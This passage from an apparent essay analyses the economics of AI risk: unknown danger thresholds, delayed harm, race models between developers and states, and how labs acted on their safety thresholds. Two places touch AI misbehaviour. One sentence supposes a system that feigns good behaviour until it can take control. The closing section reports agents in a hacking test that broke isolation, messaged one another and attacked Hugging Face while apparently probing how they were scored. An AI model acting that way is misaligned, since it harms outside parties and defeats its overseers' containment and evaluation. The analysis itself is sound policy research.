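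Economists have studied this problem for other natural limits. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, considered an underground reservoir that salt water will ruin permanently if people pump it below some unknown level. If they knew the level, the best plan would bring the reservoir to the same height wherever it started. When they don't know it, the best plan can be to keep the water where it is, anywhere within a range of heights. Within that range, pumping faster than the reservoir refills isn't worth the expected loss, even though it would be worthwhile if people knew the dangerous level. They also have no reason to let the water rise, since the present height has proved safe.

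Where people should stop therefore depends partly on how far they have already gone. By this reasoning, a developer that had gone further than was wise without causing harm should go no further, but it needn't withdraw its current model.

An unknown threshold doesn't always justify a halt. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, simulated a climate policymaker who learns about a tipping point by watching how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, but the policymaker still let the planet warm.

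A developer may object that it has no idea what F is. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) added a dislike of unknown probabilities to a similar climate model, which raised the best carbon tax only slightly. This is some evidence that a rough F can be good enough. But climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, and AI developers have no comparable way to estimate harm.

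### Harm that arrives late

Developers learn even less from a safe step if harm comes some time after the threshold is crossed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares this to skating on ever thinner ice. The first crack makes a fall inevitable, but the ice holds for a while, and in the paper's model the skater can't tell that it has cracked. With AI, someone might steal a model months before using it in an attack, or a system might behave well until it had a real opportunity to take control.

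Liski and Salanié define the "legacy of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe that hasn't yet arrived. Suppose the climber quickly takes three of his ten rungs and then stops. If one of those three was the fatal rung, disaster has a 50% chance of arriving in each following year. The legacy is 30% when he stops, 18% after one year without disaster, 10% after two, and 5% after three. If he keeps climbing during those years, he adds new risk before the old risk has faded.

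The legacy therefore depends on when people took each step as well as how far they went. A rapid recent advance leaves more undetected risk than a slow one to the same level. Decision-makers need a record of past steps to calculate the legacy. Guillouet and Martimort (2024) show in *Acting in the Darkness* that people who can observe past actions can reconstruct how the risk built up and follow the best path from there.

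Liski and Salanié find that a high legacy can justify either more caution or less, depending mainly on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If the skater can get closer to the shore before the ice gives way, he should turn back. If turning back would hardly help, he may as well keep skating.

They illustrate both cases with a pandemic in which too many infections could collapse the health system. When the planner cares mostly about economic output, a high legacy leads to more infections. In one simulation, the planner stops at an infection level of 50 if sure that no collapse is coming, but at 110 if sure that one is. When the planner cares mostly about deaths, a high legacy calls for a strict lockdown at first. If no collapse comes, the planner gradually relaxes it and lets infections return to their earlier level, but no higher.

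For AI, the second case seems closer while a company controls its model. It can restrict access or switch the model off to limit the damage from a mistake it hasn't yet noticed. Once the company has published the weights, it can't recall them, so retreating achieves less. Even then, fatalism is a poor guide for a developer. In Liski and Salanié's model, nobody can prevent a catastrophe once someone has triggered it, but with AI, more time might let people find and fix the problem.

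### Three models of the choice about AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, and he asks how many years of this a society should accept.

Jones uses standard estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death to value a year of life in the United States at about six years of an average person's consumption. A 1% risk of extinction then costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At a 2% risk the cost is 12%, and society should stop at once. Jones calls these risks "completely made up", but a range of guesses about AI could easily include both 1% and 2%.

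At the 1% risk, people eventually stop because they grow rich. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and a year of life matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption to them, the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as they get richer.

| What each doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
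|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half as much as the last doubling | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the last doubling | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The first row resembles the climber who counts only money, and the other two rows are closer to the climber who counts the loss. Jones assumes a constant hazard, so people learn nothing from a safe year, and a more capable system is no more dangerous than a weaker one. If the hazard rose with capability, as it does on the ten-rung ladder, people would have reason to stop sooner.

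Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should spread a new technology while it learns whether the technology is dangerous. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%. This is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser dangers. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth between one and five times the output of each industry using the technology, and half of those industries can't switch back.

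The chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one. On these figures, it drops from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the industries with the least to lose and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if its damages would be larger than its output. For small damages, they find the opposite. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement creates more potential for harm. Faster growth also makes the benefits lost to a short delay smaller relative to those that come later. Their calculation requires growth to stay below their 4% discount rate, which excludes the 10% growth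 that Jones imagines.

In their model, the technology improves on its own, and society decides only how widely to use it. The result therefore applies more directly to releasing an AI model than to training a more capable one.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms can be discovered only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

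For example, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does harm worth 4 in each period. Benefits in the second period count for 0.9 as much as those in the first. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but society learns whether AI is harmful. It can then give AI up if it is harmful and keep it otherwise, which makes the second period worth 0.63 on average. This outweighs the expected loss, so full adoption is worthwhile. The same is true for any chance of harm up to about 39%, compared with 25% if society could learn nothing from adoption.

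If society can't give AI up again, the same trial no longer pays, and at a 30% chance of harm the best plan is not to adopt at all. At 20%, the best plan is to begin with about two-thirds of the economy. (These figures follow from Gans's expressions for expected benefit. The cutoffs printed in his January 2024 manuscript don't match them.)

Gans is thinking mainly of harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his argument is persuasive for those. A company that notices its model giving dangerous medical advice can withdraw the model. The argument is much less persuasive for catastrophes, some of which, such as extinction, are irreversible. If the harm were 100 times the benefit instead of four times, even a reversible trial would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 2%.

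### Small steps, a halt and the cost of waiting

The best argument for continuing in small steps is that they may reveal warning signs. Suppose the climber has an 80% chance of hearing a crack when he stands on the rung just below the fatal one. He will stop if he hears it, but otherwise he plans to climb all ten rungs. Without warnings he would certainly die. Climbing one rung at a time reduces the risk to 28%. Climbing two at a time reduces it only to 68%, because he often skips the rung where he would have heard the crack.

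Small steps therefore help a lot when warnings are fairly reliable and the climber heeds them. But 28% is still far too high for someone who would lose 100 times what a rung is worth. The example also assumes the warning comes one full rung early. If the warning sign and the dangerous capability appear together, one of the failures Barnett and Thiergart describe, small steps give no protection.

A halt doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning in time. It also allows time for any delayed harm from earlier steps to appear and for researchers to study existing systems. They might learn more about where the threshold lies or find safeguards that raise it. If they learn nothing and change nothing, the developer will resume with the same hazard it faced when it stopped, apart from any delayed harm that time has ruled out. The case for a halt therefore depends on what people expect to do with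 the time.

Waiting also has downsides, such as delaying any benefits from AI. In Jones's second model, those benefits come with a single risk of extinction, at the moment people start to use AI. If each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the last, the largest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. Even for infinite consumption, it is only 7.1%. But if AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, a 29% risk would be worth taking for the 10% growth. The figure rises so much because longer lives, unlike extra money, don't lose their value as people get richer.

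That 29% comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A developer that can wait has a better option, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, adds pauses to his model. The August 2025 version, which corrects a programming error, reports that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

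Jones's death rates can give a rough estimate of how many deaths a delay would cause. If AI would save one person in 200 each year, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of 0.5% of the people alive. To save more people than that, the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by more than half a percentage point. This estimate counts every death equally, although many of the people who would die during the delay are old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. It also leaves out everyone not yet born.

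Including future generations doesn't always favour waiting. Jones imagines a world with a fixed number of births, in which AI would double everyone's lifespan. Someone who adds up the wellbeing of all future people would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to get this benefit. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt the method. Jones notes that the method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that people who disagree may want stricter limits.

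For a sole developer, the decision depends on whether waiting another year would reduce the danger enough to outweigh the benefits people lose in the meantime. But a developer with rivals can't be sure that waiting would delay the danger at all.

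## How rivals change how far each developer goes

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to take the next step in capability, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If there is no disaster, a developer that takes the step alone gains 1, while two that both take it split the market and gain 0.5 each. A disaster hurts both equally, whoever caused it. The actual threshold is at the same level for both, so once one has taken the step, the other adds no risk by following.

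The table shows what a developer can expect on average. In the last column, each step carries a separate 10% risk of a disaster that hurts both developers, and each gets the full gain of 1 if there is no disaster.

| | Disaster costs 5 | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 20, separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It steps alone | 0.4 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Only its rival steps | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
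| Both step | −0.05 | −1.55 | −2.99 |

When a disaster means a loss of 5, each developer does best by stepping, whatever its rival does. A developer that steps gains 0.4 instead of 0 if its rival stops, and loses 0.05 instead of 0.5 if its rival steps. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers step and lose 0.05 on average, although both would have preferred that neither stepped.

When the loss from a disaster is 20, a developer prefers to stop if its rival stops (a payoff of 0 rather than −1.1) but prefers to step if its rival steps (−1.55 rather than −2). Each developer should therefore stop if it thinks the other is at least 29% likely to stop, and step otherwise.

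If the risks are separate, two steps carry a 19% chance of disaster instead of 10%. A developer that follows its rival now loses 2.99 on average, compared with 2 if it stays put, so it should stop even if it is certain that its rival won't. The full gain of 1 makes stepping more attractive than it would be if the developers split the market, but stopping is still better.

The result therefore depends on how much risk a second step adds. With a common threshold, following a rival brings an expected gain of 0.45 and no extra risk, so the size of the disaster does not affect the choice of a developer whose rival is certain to step. With separate risks, following raises the chance of disaster by nine percentage points, and a developer should refuse to follow if its loss from disaster would be more than nine times the gain.

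Real dangers are a mixture of the two. If one company has already released a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less danger, though it may have weaker filters. Loss of control is closer to the last column, because each company's training run could go wrong in its own way. Some models of AI races use a third arrangement. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops unsafely advances 1.5 units per round instead of 1, but builds up a risk of a setback that only the winner faces, so an unsafe company that loses the race harms nobody.

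The example also assumes that the developers choose at the same time. If one could wait and its rival survived a step, the waiting developer would know that any threshold they share lies beyond that step, unless the harm is delayed. It could then take the same step safely, having lost only its head start.

### Cutting safety to win

Developers can also get ahead by being less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

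A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level s multiplied by e. But the team also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it ε/n, because it wins one time in n when there are n equal teams. The gain and the cost balance when

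s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because skimping on safety gains a team little when large differences in skill decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

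| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because a team that learns it is weak can compensate by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes very little care in a close race.

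In some cases, though, knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capabilities but 42% if they know everyone's. More competitors can also reduce the danger slightly. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

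Armstrong and colleagues' result doesn't mean that all secrecy is helpful, because the teams in their model can use information only to decide how many safety precautions to skip, not to check that a rival has stopped. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager examined how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

The model's least convincing assumption is that a team can remove all danger by choosing full safety, an option no developer has when the threshold is unknown. At full enmity, the model also treats a rival's success as no better than disaster, although disaster might kill everyone. The model is best read as an explanation of why competition shrinks safety margins. It leaves open how far developers would go if even careful ones could cross the threshold.

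### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

The economist David Tan disputes the intuition that developers will become more cautious as the possible disaster gets worse. His model, first circulated in December 2025 and set out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), has two rivals, either of which can be first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work.

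V is the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each rival, I the leader's cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π). D doesn't appear in that expression, so a catastrophe ten times as bad would not change the decision.

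For example, suppose deployment costs 1, has a 90% chance of being safe and gives the whole prize to the leader. The table shows how valuable the technology must be for each condition to hold.

| | Catastrophe costs each rival 20 | Catastrophe costs each rival 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Deployment benefits the leader on average | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Deployment benefits the two rivals together | 5.6 | 23.3 |

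If the technology is worth 3 and each rival would lose 20 in a catastrophe, each deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the value needed to justify deployment rises while the value that triggers it stays the same. He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

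The algebra is correct, but it compares leading only with following. Tan treats the other side's acceleration as the default, so neither rival ever considers what would happen if both held back. In the example at the start of this section, a developer certain that its rival would step should also step, however bad the disaster. Once the rival might stop, the size of the disaster matters a great deal:

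| Cost of disaster | How likely the rival must be to stop before stopping is best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 100 | 5% |

A worse disaster therefore makes restraint easier unless the rival is certain to go ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) has a similar weakness. It concludes that the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, partly because investing more is an advantage "as long as competitors are advancing". That doesn't show that a developer would advance if its competitors stopped.

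Tan cites an alternative model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes rivals before a race, while his describes a race already under way. The disagreement is then about whether today's rivals can still stop. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks, quoted in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), fit a problem of trust better than a race that no leader would want to leave, although a chief executive risks little by promising to stop if everyone else does.

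Tan's formulas suggest two ways to change the incentives. A regulator could require a deposit that the leader would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as the two rivals together would want, which Tan admits is impossible if D is the cost of global ruin. Alternatively, the rivals could share the prize. In the example, if a catastrophe costs 20, giving the follower 40% of the prize would be enough. Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster wouldn't slow the race by itself, because it would change only the rivals' estimate of D.

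### When a rival can afford to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

In one model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, compared with none if it had paused. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how harmful a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

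The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control | States level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 6 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
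| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The model of Roussel and colleagues has four strategic situations: Preemption (both race), Trust (both race or both pause), Subversion (only the leader pauses) and Safe Harmony (both pause). Subversion can occur because a state that is well ahead can pause and have a 62% chance of winning even if the laggard races. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk of racing.

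The cost of catastrophe deters states in this model because pausing reduces the danger even when the other side races. The danger depends only on how careless the winner is, and a state that pauses might still win. Two evenly matched states that both race face a 15% chance of catastrophe. If one pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12%. In Tan's model, by contrast, a rival that holds back does not reduce the danger.

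Smaller stakes and greater uncertainty both make pausing easier. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, two evenly matched states would be certain to pause once the harm from a loss of control reached 5.9 times the benefit, instead of 8.9 times. If the technology were twice as uncertain, the threshold would be 2.2 times, because cutting corners would be less likely to decide the race.

The weakest part of the model is how it treats a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, only slowly and without risk. That is much more attractive than a moratorium that keeps the technology from both states for years. The model therefore makes a pause look better for states than a real prohibition would be, and it leaves out the possibility that the danger will be just as great when the pause ends.

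Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite warnings from scientists, polls, and the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Much of this evidence is about what people say they fear, but governments can share a fear without acting on it. Donald Trump was still declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

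### How far rivals go before they stop

Developers build one AI model after another and can stop at any point, so they seldom face a single choice between racing and pausing. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes this process. Of the theoretical models discussed here, it is the closest to a race towards an unknown threshold. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but if both stop in time, they keep profiting from what they have built.

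A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which further progress would increase its profits with the hazard. If progress would raise profits by 30% a year and the hazard is 20% a year, the firm continues. Rivalry increases the profit growth from progress, because a firm that gets ahead also takes customers from its competitor.

Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm can see at once whether the other has stopped, the technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It goes no further than a firm would take it if it kept believing, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. In one of their examples, market share depends on which firm has the better technology. With values from their charts, their formulas give:

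| | Level reached | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares fixed | 1.0 | 22% |
| Shares depend on who is ahead, lower limit | 1.9 | 44% |
| Shares depend on who is ahead, upper limit | 3.5 | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how competition for customers can double or triple the total risk even if both firms are rational, know the hazard and can fully observe each other.

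Competition is more dangerous when firms are too slow to notice that a rival has stopped. If one firm stops first, its rival gets further ahead and the hazard continues, so both may race until disaster is certain. If they would notice sooner, they always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may go too far.

Distrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival is the kind that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, the firms race to disaster even when neither is that kind. At a middling level of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Better monitoring can then backfire, because a firm that will quickly learn when its rival stops has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

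In this model, a firm that stops can never start again, so a rival can easily believe its decision. A real company can resume training the next day. Its rivals can see that it has paused but not how long the pause will last.

### Slowing down until safety catches up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) drops that assumption. Firms in their newer model can slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a steady speed slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. Firms can race at top speed or keep pace with the threshold.

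Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. A year of progress at top speed raises a firm's own profits by about 40% and lowers its rival's by about 20%. If both race, their profits grow at about 20% a year. If both keep pace with safety, they grow at about 10%. For a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the model then gives three cases:

| Hazard when firms race | What rivals do |
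|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Race |
| Between 10% and 20% a year | Either race or keep pace with safety |
| Above 20% a year | Keep pace with safety, if they start at the threshold |

The first cutoff is the extra growth that both firms get from racing. If the hazard is below it, even two firms that trusted each other completely would prefer to race. The second cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up when it slows down while its rival races. If the hazard is above it, a firm does better by slowing down, even against a rival that always races. Between the cutoffs, firms do best if both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone.

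Contrary to Tan's result, greater danger does deter firms in this model, because each firm can respond to what the other does and neither has to assume that its rival will race. But they begin to cooperate only when the risk is very high. They would still race at a hazard of 9% a year, which amounts to about a 60% chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. If the firms also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower level of risk.

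Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 90% of the firms' top speed in the example, the cutoffs would be 2% and 4% a year, because firms would give up much less growth to keep pace with safety.

Firms also find it harder to cooperate if they can hide their latest models. In the middle range, a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 25% a year and the hazard is 11%, they can sustain a slow pace only if each learns of the other's new models within about eight months. At a hazard of 15%, they can tolerate a delay of about four years.

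This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger. The effect depends on what firms can do with the information. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind may be tempted to cut corners, while a firm that knows a rival has slowed down can slow down too without being taken advantage of.

The newer model's most doubtful assumption is that both firms know exactly how fast they can go without danger and can tell at once whether a rival has gone faster. If neither knows where the safety threshold is, a firm that sincerely believes it is being careful may seem to its rival to be cheating. The rival could then carry out the threat to resume racing, which deters both from cheating in the middle range, and start a race by mistake.

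### The case for racing and the case against it

A developer might accept all of this and still argue that it should race because it is more careful than whoever would otherwise win. Tan's formulas can express this argument. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for the developer, going first reduces its expected loss by 2. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1 in the earlier example, so it would deploy even if AI had no other value. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the developer's fear of catastrophe.

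The argument is sound if the developer is right about both probabilities and the rival won't wait. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and they can't both be right. A smaller disaster might then make each of them hurry, because each would fear the other's mistakes more.

Being safer than a rival isn't enough to justify racing against it, because a developer's entry can make the race itself more dangerous. In an invented example, a careless company would win unopposed, with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful company joins, both take less care over safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 15% if the careful company wins and 30% if the careless one does. The careful company's entry reduces the overall risk only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. If each is equally likely to win, the risk rises to 22.5%.

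A large lead might also give a careful developer time to pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state well ahead can pause while its rival races. But to get such a lead, a developer must first pass through a stage when it is nearly level with its rivals, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

Governments have a further reason to race if they fear living under a rival's power more than they fear the technology. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. If China will go ahead regardless, and the winner can dominate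 the world, an American halt gives up the chance to win and may do little to reduce the danger.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give three reasons against racing. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is that a race makes war more likely. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and tests of them are imprecise, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack before that happened, or let AI systems make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time. The third is that the winner could lose control of the AI it had built.

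Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American effort to beat China could prompt China to start racing. Alibaba's plans are some evidence against their view, though one company's investment doesn't establish what its government intends.

People also disagree about how much the winner would gain. Some analysts fear that a country could use superintelligence to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts, and that others think spies would soon steal any advantage. If the sceptics are right, a country that comes second loses much less, and the argument for accepting a high risk of catastrophe is weaker.

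The case for racing is strongest when the rival is certain to continue, is much less careful and would keep a lasting advantage. All three must hold at once, and the evidence for each is disputed. But the arguments against racing don't show that stopping alone would make anyone safe. If the dangerous threshold is the same for both countries, one that stops while its rival continues still faces the risk its rival creates.

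### Companies and states as players

The players in these models know the hazard, agree about it and pursue a single goal. Real developers disagree about the hazard, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose disaster costs 20 in the two-player example, but one developer believes the hazard is 1% instead of 10%. It expects to gain 0.79 by stepping alone and 0.295 if both step, so it steps whatever its rival does. The other developer still believes the hazard is 10% and would have stopped if its rival had, but it now prefers to follow, so both step even though it thinks the race is a terrible idea. Yudkowsky and Soares's emphasis on optimism therefore matters even if most developers are realistic.

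A developer with more rivals also needs greater trust that each will stop. With one rival and a loss of 20 from a disaster, a developer should stop if the rival is at least 29% likely to stop. If it has five rivals that decide independently, and the developers that go ahead share the gain equally, each rival would have to be about 76% likely to stop.

AI companies are fairly similar to the profit-seeking firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, because they earn money from each new AI system, watch one another closely and can change course. They fit winner-takes-all models less well, because several of them can sell similar systems at once. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, however many people a disaster kills, so its shareholders might count a disaster as a loss of 5 when the public would count it as 100. The same step would then be a prisoner's dilemma for the companies but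 a matter of trust for governments that counted the whole loss. A chief executive who expects to die in the disaster may see it more as the public does, but still has to answer to investors.

States have more reason than companies to consider the whole loss, at least among their own citizens. They also have more to fear from falling behind, because no higher authority protects them from a dominant rival. No authority can make the United States and China slow down together the way a government can with its own companies.

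States, too, are made up of actors with their own interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians compete in a four-year presidential election cycle, which may lead them to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies also lobby their governments. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would also benefit his company.

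Whether a developer stops depends heavily on what it expects its rivals to do. It can get some idea from statements like those of Hassabis and Amodei, but it can learn more from what a rival does when one of the rival's models reaches a threshold and stopping would be expensive.

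## What developers did when they reached their own thresholds

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several times that they had reached one of their written thresholds or could no longer rule out having done so. For six cases, the table shows whether the company knew it had reached the threshold and what it did next.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Did the company know? | What it did |
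|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | No, but it couldn't rule it out | Added safeguards and released the model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High in biology and chemistry | No, it had no definitive evidence | Added safeguards and released the model |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High in cybersecurity | No, it acted as a precaution | Added safeguards and released the model |
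| August to September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity | Not on 7 August, but it did by 1 September | Paused some work, restricted hacking functions and began release on 3 September |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Two levels of help with biological and chemical weapons | It judged the model past the first level and, with some uncertainty, short of the second | Kept its existing biological safeguards and released the model |
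| November 2026 | No single model (Anthropic) | AI doubling the pace of AI progress | It expected the doubling but hadn't observed it | Told investors it had met the threshold and began to assess the implications |

Companies concluded that a particular model had reached the level in question in only two cases, Astra and Mythos 5.1. In all five cases that concerned a particular model, the company released it. The thresholds have so far worked mostly as conditions for release. When companies stopped work, they usually did so because their models had misbehaved.

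### Precaution without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't determined whether the model had passed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It therefore treated the model as if it had passed the threshold, tightening security around the model's weights and adding filters against weapons-related requests.

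OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the system had reached High in biology, but OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same precaution for that programming model, the first that OpenAI had treated as High in cybersecurity.

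This approach answers part of the argument that developers will cross a threshold without noticing. A company that takes precautions as soon as it can't rule out a capability only needs tests good enough to show when it can no longer be sure the model lacks that capability. If the precautions turn out to be unnecessary, some people with good reasons to ask about virology don't get an answer.

But the company gave up fairly little by taking precautions in these cases, because it could add filters and still sell the model. If a threshold required it to halt development, it would give up far more by being cautious under the same uncertainty, and it would have a stronger motive to find its test results reassuring.

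### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

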